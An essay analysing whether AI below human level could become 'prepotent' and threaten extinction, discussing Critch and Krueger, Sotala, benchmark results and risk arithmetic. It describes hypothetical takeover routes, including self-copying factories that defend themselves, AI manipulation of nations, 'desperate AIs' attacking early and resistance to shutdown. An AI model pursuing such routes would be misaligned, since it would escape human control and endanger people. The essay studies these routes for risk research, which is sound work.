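# Prepotent AI Below Human Level: Could an AI That Is Not Generally Intelligent Threaten Humanity's Survival?

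## What "prepotent", "human-level" and "existential risk" mean

Prepotent artificial intelligence is a hypothetical kind of AI whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people could not stop. Critch and Krueger (2020) introduced the idea in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They wanted a word for AI that could endanger the human species without first matching human intelligence. Their argument leaves open whether an AI that is very good at a few things and poor at others could wipe out humanity or permanently end human control over the future.

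In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch illustrated prepotence with two examples. The first is a robot that sells solar panels door to door, so cheaply that nearly every roof ends up with them. Fossil fuels lose their market, countries depend less on one another for energy, and world politics shifts. The robot isn't prepotent, despite its enormous effect, because people could halt the change by agreeing not to answer the door. The second is a small factory that builds more factories, mines its own materials, does its own science and makes weapons to defend itself. It is prepotent because people might fail to shut it down even if everyone alive agreed to try.

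### Prepotent, transformative and unsurvivable AI

Critch and Krueger call an AI prepotent if it meets two conditions. It is *at least as impactful as humanity* if its effects would be "at least as significant as humanity's transformation of the Earth thus far", including farming and industry. It is *unstoppable to humanity* if no collective of humans living at the time could stop or reverse the transformation it causes, "even if every human in the collective were suddenly in unanimous agreement" that it should end. Changing only the form of the transformation does not count as stopping it.

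Many technologies persist because some people profit from them while others object. These are not prepotent under this definition, because everyone acting together could stop them. Whether any real system could meet such a strict condition is a separate question. Critch offered electricity as a borderline case. He thought humanity could probably give it up if everyone decided to tomorrow, though the transition would be very difficult.

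Critch and Krueger also use "AI system" broadly, to mean any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or were built by the same company. A single program could be prepotent, and so could all the AI products in the world economy taken together, even if no one program stood out as the dangerous one.

Transformative AI roughly meets the clause about impact. Prepotent AI is transformative AI that people also cannot stop. Unsurvivable AI is prepotent AI whose deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot live. Critch and Krueger also call this "misaligned prepotent AI", or MPAI. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he preferred "unsurvivable" and that some early readers had talked them into the other label. His preference seems right, because "misaligned" normally describes an AI that fails to act on somebody's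 goals and values, and an AI could fail very badly at this while leaving everyone alive.

A system can also move into a narrower set after people have begun to use it. Critch and Krueger count the moment a system already in use becomes prepotent as a separate "deployment event", because the loss of control from then on may be much the same as if it had been prepotent when first deployed. Humanity has fewer options at each step. People may still be able to undo what a transformative AI has done. With a prepotent AI they can perhaps steer the effects, and with an unsurvivable one they can no longer prevent extinction.

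The broadest category, transformative AI, is the least clearly defined. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) collected four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. The best known comes from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, who meant AI that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Michael Horowitz defined it by ability instead of effects, as AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone hold that every transformative change is "practically irreversible", meaning that once it has happened, no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available.

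If that is right, transformative AI looks close to prepotent AI, but the two tests apply at different times. Once solar panels cover every roof and the oil states have lost their income, nobody can restore the old politics, so the change is practically irreversible by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's standard. Critch's point was that people could have refused to buy the panels while the change was under way. Prepotence requires that people be unable to stop the change at any time after the AI is deployed.

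### Effects on the world, and skills

Prepotence is defined by what an AI does to the world relative to what humanity can do about it, not by how intelligent the AI is. A human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches a capable adult across the full range of mental abilities.

Neither prepotence nor human-level ability implies the other. Suppose an AI equalled a well-educated adult at everything and ran as a single copy on a single computer. It would have about as much control over the Earth as one such adult, which is very little. Millions of fast copies might have far more, but because of their number and speed. A system could also, in principle, meet both clauses of the definition of prepotence while failing tests that a schoolchild would pass, because the definition doesn't require any particular skills. Critch and Krueger name three capabilities that might be enough: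 technological autonomy, rapid self-replication and social acumen.

In an online summary of *ARCHES* (2020), Critch calls prepotence a property "weaker than human-level AI, AGI, or superintelligence" that is still adequate to pose a substantial existential risk. The word "weaker" can mislead, because in logic a stronger property guarantees a weaker one. Human-level ability does not guarantee prepotence, as the example of the single human-level AI on one computer shows. Critch is better read as claiming that an AI may be able to be prepotent without full human ability. A definition cannot establish this, because it is a claim about which machines are possible.

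Because prepotence is relative, an AI can also gain or lose it without changing. The same software might be unstoppable in a world that had connected everything to one network but not in a world with better defences, even though a skill test of the software alone would give the same score in both.

"Below human level" is also ambiguous. It can mean weaker than people at every mental task, or at some tasks that matter. The serious dispute is about the second kind of AI. Every capability on Critch and Krueger's list involves outdoing humanity at something. The bar is very high for technological autonomy, which they define as outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals. An AI that could do that would be below human level only in the sense that a brilliant chemist who cannot drive, remember names or follow a conversation is below the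 level of an ordinary adult.

### Uneven ability profiles

Researchers often call a system with such a mixture of superhuman and subhuman skills "jagged". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this jaggedness in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult. They divide these skills into ten broad abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on about a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of an "AGI score".

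They applied the scheme to two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each figure below is out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
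| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (out of 100)** | **27** | **57** |

The total scores are now out of date, but GPT-5's scores on individual abilities show why "below human level" needs explaining. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories, so it could work through calculus but could not retain what a user had taught it the week before. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total for this reason. They write that a system with a score of 90% but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limits it.

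The total AGI score is also a poor guide to danger, which it was never meant to measure. Auditory processing carries the same weight as reasoning, so a system could lose ten points for being deaf without being any worse at finding flaws in software. And because the tests stop at the level of a proficient adult, a model that is as good at mathematics as a strong student gets the same full marks as one that is better than any living mathematician. The score therefore shows where a system falls short of that level but not how far it exceeds it, and the argument over prepotence is largely about a system's strongest abilities.

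Hendrycks and colleagues deal with peaks in capability separately, in a list of "strategically relevant" kinds of AI that can arrive before or after AGI. Pandemic AI can engineer and produce new, infectious and virulent pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Cyberwarfare AI can design and carry out sophisticated, multi-stage campaigns against critical infrastructure such as energy grids, financial systems and defence networks. Self-Sustaining AI can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence. Of these, Self-Sustaining AI comes closest to meeting the requirement that prepotent AI be unstoppable, though its attempts to defend itself may still fail.

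The paper has more than thirty authors, including Yoshua Bengio, who has warned at length about catastrophic risk from AI, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for language models. So people who disagree about much else signed a text that defines the power to start a pandemic separately from general intelligence. But the list includes no argument that anyone could build a Pandemic AI whose other abilities were poor, or that such a system could wipe out humanity.

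### Are the models of late 2026 human-level?

Models have improved a lot since those scores, and much of the argument about how much has centered on one test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying moves. People with no preparation solved every game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. The scoring rule exaggerated the gap somewhat, because it squares the ratio of the person's move count to the AI's. A model that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 earns 1% for the level, not 10%.

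By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stood at 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the low score puzzled the company's staff, because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Part of the apparent unevenness in the model's abilities came from the test, because ARC Prize's software discarded the model's reasoning after each move. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material, the score rose to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such general-purpose settings as fair, provided that any customer could use them and that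 companies reported settings and costs clearly. He ruled out software written to beat the benchmark.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard set-up, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter set-up, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the model "a meaningful step change" in a comment that OpenAI printed in its launch announcement.

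TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* supports the claim in its title by pointing out that the adapter scored 96.7% with Astra's reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above Astra's Standard result at maximum effort. The Standard figures are the right ones for comparing companies' models, and the rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is startling. The case for the higher figure is stronger when the question is what an AI could do in the world. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, because the core model alone no longer represents what people deploy. They admit that, awkwardly, a model then seems to gain intelligence from the software around it.

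ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI under either set-up. It says this is because the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Mike Knoop, another co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. Gains on ARC-AGI-3 may also not fully transfer to other tasks. The Decoder reports that when a researcher tested Claude Opus 5 on a private collection of interactive puzzles in July, the model improved on its predecessor by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

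Other measurements show how ragged the profile still is. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) puts Google's newest model level with Astra at 53 on an index that combines many tests. Yet on an earlier version of that index, TNW reports, Astra had scored no higher than the model it replaced, with losses in banking support, scientific programming and long-context reasoning offsetting gains elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads* has Argon ahead of Astra by 68.9% to 63.1% on the Vals Index, a measure of work in fields such as finance, law and coding. And the company that had just produced near-perfect scores at unfamiliar games had a model that made things up a good deal. Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 54% for Astra and 15% for Argon, in the figures that Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* relays.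 (TNW gives 51% for Astra, and OpenAI's own test, which works differently, gave about 4%.)

Whether these systems are "human-level" depends partly on the facts and partly on where one draws the line. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing each system with a representative sample of adults on ten faculties. Their list overlaps with Hendrycks and colleagues' ten, but it includes social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and leaves out speed. A system above the median person on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each, while one in the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anybody. Both might fairly be called human-level, despite the large difference in ability. Burnell and colleagues also judged in March that existing tests covered learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition too thinly to build such profiles reliably. On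 the evidence here, the strongest models of late 2026 are superhuman at some tasks, have lost one of their best-documented weaknesses in the past six months, and remain unreliable in ways that would get a human colleague dismissed. Their profiles are uneven, and we can ask what their strongest abilities could do without first settling whether they count as AGI.

### Extinction, existential risk and catastrophe

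Writers also differ over what "existential risk" means. Critch and Krueger use the term only for human extinction, which is the simplest outcome to define because it means that no humans remain. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who largely brought the term into use, defined it more broadly. Critch's interviewer at the Future of Life Institute paraphrased Bostrom's definition as a risk that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life originating on Earth. A totalitarian regime that lasted forever would qualify, even if all its citizens were alive and healthy.

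Critch had a practical reason for the narrow usage. People mostly agree on whether humans exist, but they can argue endlessly about which futures are as bad as extinction, and he did not want researchers working against large dangers to divide over that ranking. He suggested "societal scale risk" for outcomes that may or may not be as bad as extinction. The drawback of the narrow usage is that it leaves no name for humanity losing the power to decide what happens to its own planet, which a prepotent AI would bring about almost by definition. Critch imagined a prepotent system that builds infrastructure for everyone's health and education and looks after people indefinitely. This would not be an existential catastrophe in his usage, but it could be one in Bostrom's, depending on how much of humanity's potential was lost along with control. It is clearest to keep "existential" for the wider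 sense and to say "extinction" when only that is meant.

Global catastrophe is a still wider class that includes any harm on a world scale, even if humanity recovers. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be among the worst events in history, but it would leave more than seven billion people to rebuild. The distinction matters in arguments about limited AI because one highly developed skill might well be enough to cause a catastrophe of that size. Extinction requires that the harm reach everyone, including people on remote islands and in sealed bunkers, and that any survivors of the initial harm fail to recover.

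## The case that a few crucial capabilities are enough

Most arguments that AI could end humanity begin with a machine that outperforms people at everything. Katja Grace (2022) sets out the usual version in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* in order to look for weaknesses in it. It starts with AI systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human and holds that they would probably pursue goals, partly because goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable. Critch and Krueger start with less capable systems. They look for small sets of abilities that could be enough to endanger humanity's survival, which they call "minimum viable existential risks".

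Critch and Krueger have two reasons for not starting with superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. They accept that the idea simplifies the argument, since superintelligence seems physically possible and could plausibly threaten everyone. But Bostrom's definition includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, and a dangerous system might not need all of these. His case that people could not stop a superintelligence also relies on the "instrumental convergence thesis", the claim that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to gather resources and avoid shutdown. That case works only if the AI behaves roughly like a rational agent. Critch and Krueger want an argument that also covers a system with no meaningful goals, or many systems with no common plan.

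Critch also had a practical motive. He told the Future of Life Institute that systems short of superintelligence might be threatening enough, so he didn't want people to put off work on existential risk until superintelligence arrived.

Writers who focus on much stronger AI have made similar concessions. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) prefers to define human-level AI as the point at which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. He adds that he doesn't think the threats he worries about require it, which leaves open how far below that level the danger begins. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, reports that even skills that were strong in only a few narrow areas could be enough to take over much of the accessible universe. But Bostrom had in mind a "wise singleton",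 an actor that is patient, careful about existential risks and free of opponents. A new AI on Earth would have eight billion potential opponents, so his claim is weaker support for the possibility that a few capabilities would be enough.

### Three routes to prepotence

Critch and Krueger's first candidate is technological autonomy, the ability to outdo all the world's top researchers and engineers combined. An AI with this ability might build other AI systems that are prepotent, or it might expand its own scientific and industrial activity until people could no longer contend with it, much as wild animals cannot contend with human industry.

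Such a system could do without many human abilities, such as charm or knowing how to comfort a child. It might not even need to understand politics if its defences were good enough. Critch's self-copying factory, for example, keeps people from shutting it down by aiming nuclear weapons at them.

Research at that level requires many abilities, however. The AI has to choose problems worth solving, plan months of work, remember which experiments failed, work out why, and keep mines and workshops running when something breaks. A machine that did all this better than all human experts combined would have most of the abilities that people usually mean by general intelligence, at a level no human has reached.

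Critch's factory may be closer to a limited AI than the formal definition suggests. It needs competent engineering, but it might make up for mediocre science by working fast and in large numbers. If so, much of the danger comes from copying, and the factory is at least partly an example of replication.

Suppose a technologically autonomous AI builds a successor that makes the Earth uninhabitable. Critch and Krueger ask in a footnote whether the original system "brought about" the extinction, and they leave the question open. It matters here because the successor might be superhuman at everything, which would make this an ordinary superintelligence scenario that began with a narrower machine.

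Replicating quickly requires far less intelligence. An AI would be prepotent by this route if it could copy itself and consume the Earth's physical resources too quickly for human civilisation to intervene. It would need a reliable way to copy itself, a supply of energy and materials, and a way to get past human efforts to contain it. It could do without language, social skill, scientific curiosity or any understanding of what humans are.

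Critch and Krueger explain this with a virus. A virus takes apart the cells of a much larger organism for the resources to copy itself, and the copies spread to more cells. The organism may die as a side effect. A person with a fatal infection is cleverer than the virus in every respect, but that doesn't help, because survival depends on whether the virus can overwhelm or get around the immune system, which they call "a domain-specific problem". By the same reasoning, a machine that could get past the one defence that stops runaway copying would not have to beat humanity at diplomacy or physics.

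The danger from a self-replicating machine depends heavily on how fast it replicates. If the number of machines doubles every day, one machine becomes about a trillion in forty days. After twenty days there are only about a million, and people have another twenty days to notice and respond. If the number doubles every year, they have twenty years. The same machine, with no change in its intelligence, could be unstoppable at the faster rate and a manageable nuisance at the slower one.

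Viruses show that something unintelligent can beat something intelligent, but they are less useful as a guide to where a winning design comes from. The viruses that get past our immune systems evolved through natural selection among enormous numbers of variants. A machine that could eat the Earth would need a designer, and designing it might take something close to technological autonomy. Killing a species is also harder than killing a single body. Critch himself told the Future of Life Institute that if something destroyed half of humanity, the other half would be quite likely to act once they noticed, so society has lots of "off switches".

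Critch thought replication was less plausible than technological autonomy, though he said he had no strong position. He suggested it might depend on nanotechnology, meaning molecular-scale machines, and imagined people suffocating on the machines or their exhaust. Nobody has built anything like this. Software is easy to copy, but even a billion copies of a program don't use up farmland unless they control equipment that does.

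The remaining route is social acumen, the ability to manipulate nations into handing over control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch imagined an AI that gives convincing speeches, wins office and brokers deals between countries until it is too embedded for anyone to oppose. When people try to organise against it, it whispers, threatens and makes offers until they fall out again. The system would have to be extremely good at using language, predicting what people will do and keeping track of its promises. It would not need to be good at robotics, mathematics or original science, because people would keep running the mines and laboratories for it.

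Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust as evidence that words can do damage on this scale. They attribute it in large part to the influential "natural language outputs" of one human being. The example is only partly convincing. It shows how much harm a persuasive speaker can do in an unstable country, but Hitler had the general intelligence of an adult, and he had a state and an army to carry out his orders. He was also not unstoppable, since other countries defeated him.

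Social acumen also fits awkwardly with the requirement that even unanimous agreement could not stop a prepotent AI. An AI whose only power is setting people against one another seems to fail this test, because its power depends on preventing such agreement. Critch could reply that people who agree on an aim may still fail to coordinate for long enough to achieve it. That seems right, but the AI would be much harder to stop once people had handed it something they could no longer control, such as weapons or the power supply. Social acumen is probably best seen as a way of acquiring prepotence rather than as prepotence itself.

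Critch said that all three routes could happen "without being generally superintelligent", a modest claim that is very likely true. The stronger claim, that any of them could happen *below human level*, is harder to support. Replication speed supports it most clearly in principle, but its machine is the one we have least reason to think anyone could build. Technological autonomy is more plausible, but an AI that had it would far exceed people at most of what matters. Social acumen is the best candidate for an ability that is both fairly narrow and fairly realistic, though it works only as long as people keep cooperating.

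### Why losing control might mean extinction

Even if a limited AI could become prepotent, it might leave people alive. Critch and Krueger offer the human fragility argument as a reason to expect that it wouldn't. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A prepotent AI changes the Earth on a global scale, and people cannot stop or reverse the change.
2. Humans can survive only if many physical conditions hold together: enough oxygen, liquid water, few poisons in the air and water, and suitable radiation, air pressure, temperature and food.
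3. Most possible future states of the Earth violate at least one of these conditions.
4. Nobody has made an effort to keep the AI's effects within the limits that humans need.
5. Therefore, deploying the AI would probably make the Earth unsurvivable.

The first premise is true by definition. The second is clearly true, and Critch and Krueger contrast it with the wide range of places where machines can work, including the bottom of the ocean, space and Mars. A machine could therefore keep working while the air became unbreathable.

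The third premise gets much of its force from the number of conditions. Critch and Krueger concede that any particular path to an unsurvivable Earth is unlikely, but they think it much likelier that some path or other would come about. Take the seven conditions listed above, and suppose that an unstoppable change has a 10% chance of ruining each one, independently of the rest. The chance that all seven survive is 0.9 multiplied by itself seven times, or about 48%. So the chance of extinction is about 52%, although every single condition was likely to be fine. (The 10% is invented for the sake of the example.)

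This argument has no premise about intelligence. If anything, a narrow system might be worse than a broad one, because it might lack the information that its exhaust was poisonous to people. An AI with information about what humans need would not necessarily provide it, but an AI without that information would keep us alive only by luck or because its builders had set suitable limits.

The argument's weak point is the comparison with planets, because nobody generates AI systems arbitrarily. Critch and Krueger say that an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI would most likely be unsurvivable, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be. But no one has tried to make a randomly chosen planet habitable, whereas companies design AI systems, train them largely on things that humans wrote, test them, and withdraw the ones that behave badly. Almost every possible arrangement of aircraft parts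 would fail to fly, but real aircraft fly because engineers do not choose the arrangement at random.

Two further facts count against the comparison. The Earth is habitable now, so a prepotent AI would be changing a world that starts within the limits for human survival. And humanity's own transformation of the Earth, the only one of this size we have seen, has left more people alive than ever before. Critch and Krueger would answer that changes can accumulate until they break one of the conditions, and that human activity now threatens human survival. Our transformation of the Earth also differs from a machine's in an important way, because people who poison their water get sick and so have a strong reason to stop, while a machine that does not drink lacks that reason.

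Critch and Krueger anticipated the main objection, writing that the danger depends on the distribution from which the AI comes, which depends in turn on how much effort humanity puts into constraining AI through coordinated safety work. The fourth premise is therefore conditional, since people should expect to die if they build a prepotent AI carelessly but may survive if they build it with great care. Critch and Krueger say they cannot tell how much care would be enough.

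This answer saves the argument, but the argument no longer establishes how likely extinction is. That depends on how careful companies and governments are, and they are obviously careful to some extent. Getting from the fragility of humans to a high probability of extinction requires a separate reason to think that the usual ways of selecting safe products will fail here.

Engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, but people could not recover from a first disaster with prepotent AI and try again. Selection also works only on systems that somebody has chosen. Critch and Krueger describe a powerful AI that one group runs to manage machine-learning projects online. It lacks one mental ability it needs to become prepotent. A different group then publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and the system finds it. The result is a prepotent AI that neither group designed or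 tested.

The selection objection also assumes that the people selecting want humanity to survive. Critch estimates in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are content to cause human extinction in the service of other goals. His evidence is conversations with hundreds of colleagues, so the figure could easily be wrong. But a single careless or hostile developer who could build a prepotent system alone would be enough.

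Critch and Krueger cite Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that catastrophic failures should be expected in complex systems whose parts are tightly linked. They also cite more encouraging work on highly reliable organisations, which suggests that good management can keep hazardous systems running for decades without an incident. But decades are not long enough, because a prepotent AI would have to keep the Earth survivable indefinitely. A system with a 1% chance of disaster each year has a 74% chance of getting through thirty years safely, but only a 37% chance of getting through a hundred.

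Critch concluded that nobody should build prepotent AI. He told the Future of Life Institute that the makers of such an AI would have to steer through a "keyhole" of futures in which everything humans need stays within bounds, whereas people who keep control can notice a mistake and gradually correct it. He also allowed that he might be confused and that the problem might be easy. The human fragility argument is best taken as a warning about what happens once people have lost control, and it has no bearing on whether a limited AI could take control from them.

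### Sotala's crucial capabilities

Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, made a related argument before Critch and Krueger did. He states it most fully in a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019). "Disjunctive" here means that disaster could happen in any of several ways, rather than only through one chain of events.

In a 2018 blog post about the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala says that the usual argument has two steps: an AGI could become superintelligent, and superintelligence would let it take over the world. He points out that we care about superintelligence because we assume it includes whatever mental abilities a takeover requires. An AGI with only those abilities would be just as worrying, even if it were "dumb" in every other way. He calls them crucial capabilities and argues in the chapter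 that they could appear at any point between today's narrow AI and full superintelligence.

This is a good reply to the objection that superintelligence makes no sense because intelligence has many dimensions. As Sotala says, an AI needs to be superhuman only along the dimensions that matter for a takeover. But the argument does not show that only a few matter. A takeover could require many capabilities, and an AI that had all of them might be hard to tell apart from a superintelligence. Sotala was also writing mainly about AGI, so his "dumb" system may have had some general competence as well as its special strengths.

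His own examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and he says that others no doubt exist. Only social manipulation is also on Critch and Krueger's list, which includes technological autonomy and fast replication. Those two are ways for an AI to displace people from the Earth, while cyberwarfare and biological warfare are ways to hurt them. An AI that designed a terrible pathogen might kill a great many people and still depend on the survivors for electricity.

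Sotala allows for this by lowering the standard. He replaces Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which means enough superiority to dominate the world completely, with a "major strategic advantage", which means enough "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He counts an event as catastrophic if it could do serious damage on a global scale and kill ten million people or more. An AI could cause such a catastrophe without ever dominating the world, for example if it destroyed itself in the same attack.

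One strong ability could more easily give an AI a major strategic advantage than a decisive one, but a disaster that killed ten million people would kill about one person in eight hundred, which is far from extinction. Sotala suggests that such a disaster could lead to a worse one through "global turbulence", a state in which institutions are under strain and countries find it harder to coordinate and plan. The world could then be less able to prevent a second disaster, caused by another AI project that got out of control. This is possible, but a disaster can also frighten people into improving their defences, and Sotala's scenario works only if the second AI arrives before they have done so.

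How capable an AI must be to pose a major risk depends on the world around it. Sotala gives the example of biological warfare, where the skill required depends on how good the world's defences against biological attack are. A mediocre designer of pathogens could be very dangerous in a world without vaccines, while even a brilliant one might achieve little if the world could detect and treat a new disease within days. Sotala adds that whoever is authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence. The danger in that case comes from access to the weapons much more than from intelligence.

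Sotala also explains why an AI might attack before it was strong enough to win reliably. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success today. If it waits a year, its chance will rise to 40%, but there is a 90% chance that a rival AI will have moved first and ruined its plans. Waiting therefore gives it only a 4% chance overall (40% of the remaining 10%), so it does better to act at once. In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", several escaped systems reason this way and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. The scenario requires systems that can compare long-term plans and estimate their rivals' strength. A program that could only design pathogens would not reason like this, although a person using it might.

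### Adding up separate routes

Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, argues that any one of several pathways would be enough for a catastrophe, so people must deal with all of them. The paper responds to a common criticism that arguments about AI risk need too many things to go wrong in a row. According to critics, the AI has to escape, gain power, do so quickly and avoid detection, and each extra step makes the story less likely.

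*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short reference article on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how each kind of model bounds the probability of a disaster. In a conjunctive model, several conditions must all hold, so the disaster is at most as likely as the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. The article gives Carlsmith's model of power-seeking AI as an example of a conjunctive model.

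Suppose there are five routes by which a limited AI could cause a catastrophe, each with a 4% chance, and suppose that they are independent. The chance that none of them happens is 0.96 multiplied by itself five times, or about 82%:

1 − (0.96)^5 ≈ 18%

So five small risks combine into a fairly large one. If people block one route completely but not the other four, the total risk falls only to about 15%, which is the arithmetic behind Sotala's warning.

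Each route is itself a chain of steps, however, so the conjunctive and disjunctive pictures are compatible. For a five-step route to have a 4% chance, each step must have, on average, a slightly better than even chance of happening once the earlier ones have. Even 4% is hard to justify for a route that nobody has described in detail. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports a "notable lack of concrete, step-by-step processes" leading from present AI to a catastrophic threat. Critch called his own three examples "science fiction scenarios", and Critch and Krueger say they are not trying to show that existential risk from AI is likely. The 4% figures above illustrate how risks combine and are not estimates based on evidence.

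Independence is doubtful too. With five routes at 4% each, the total chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from 4% to 20%, depending on how the routes are related. It is 20% if no two can happen together, because the chances then simply add up. Critch's forecasts in 2024 had this form. He gave about a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and dies out, and a further 50% chance that it survives this but gradually hands the Earth over to AGI and dies out later, from pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. Nobody can go extinct twice, so the total is 85%. (These are forecasts about AGI, and it would be a mistake to quote them as estimates for weaker systems.)

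At the other extreme, the total is 4% if the routes always happen together or not at all. The true total is probably in between, because the routes are likely to share causes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world is badly prepared for dangerous AI. In a badly prepared world each route has a 20% chance, and in a well-prepared world none of them can happen. Each route still has a 4% chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls from 18% to about 13%, because the catastrophes are concentrated in the badly prepared worlds.

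One route can also make another easier. Sotala describes how a surplus of computing hardware could speed up the design of faster machines, which could then speed up the design of more intelligent ones. An AI with some skill at persuasion might convince people to give it access to a laboratory, where it could get better at biology. The 4% for biology would then be too low unless it already includes cases in which persuasion came first. So although shared causes make the simple sum too high, the figures being added may be too low if they leave out these interactions.

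Shared defences matter in much the same way as shared causes. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* mentions that Barrett and Baum suggested using fault trees for this kind of problem in 2017. A fault tree is an engineer's diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, and theirs would combine the ways an AI can go wrong with the ways protections can fail. Suppose one safeguard, such as a way of cutting off the computers an AI runs on, would block all five routes if it worked, and it has an even chance of working. It would then cut the total risk from 18% to about 9%, a much bigger improvement than blocking one route completely.

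The most important thing the routes have in common may be the skills needed to defeat humanity. If any successful attempt needs a wide range of skills at once, an AI with only one or two of them fails on every route, and adding more routes hardly raises the total risk.

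## The case that defeating humanity takes ability in every field

Many sceptics and some of the people most worried about extinction believe that defeating humanity would take a wide range of skills. The two groups disagree about whether AI will acquire all those skills.

### The bullseye argument

A common argument for alarm is that only a few of all the AIs anyone could possibly build would have goals that are safe for humans, so building a safe one is like hitting a small bullseye from a long way off. The sceptical bullseye argument adds a second small target, because an AI that wipes out humanity must be able to do it as well as want to, and few possible AIs would be able to. People have general intelligence, yet none of the eight billion alive could conquer the world. A very clever machine might also fail if its owners confined it or other machines were hunting it.

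Putting the two questions together gives four cases:

| | Does not want to end humanity | Wants to end humanity |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot do it** | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
| **Can do it** | Friendly superman | Human extinction |

On this view, a flawed tool can hurt people by accident or in the wrong hands, but it cannot kill everyone. A "friendly superman" is a very capable AI that does not want to kill everyone, and its mistakes supposedly would not destroy humanity. In a third case, the "warning shot", an AI attacks and loses, which puts people on their guard. Humanity therefore survives if developers learn to build machines that do not want to kill everyone before they build machines that can.

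The four cases need not be equally likely. Suppose, for illustration, that one new AI in a million is friendly and one in a billion could take over the world. Out of a billion AIs, about a thousand would be friendly and about one could take over. Nearly all would be hostile but too weak. The two traits may also be linked, since a weak AI that judges its chances correctly has a reason not to attack. AIs capable of takeover may not stay rare for long, because an AI that improves itself could gain ability very quickly.

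A system like Critch and Krueger's self-copying machine does not fit the table. It has no goal of killing anyone, so it would have to count as a friendly superman, which is plainly wrong. But it still needs the capability to defeat humanity, and the bullseye argument is more useful on that point.

A plan against all of humanity has many hard steps, which is one reason to expect that few AIs could carry one out. In a well-known scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI designs proteins that somebody mixes in a beaker, which leads to microscopic factories and then to weapons. People also own nearly all the resources, can live and fight without computers, and can delete the AI at any time before it rebels.

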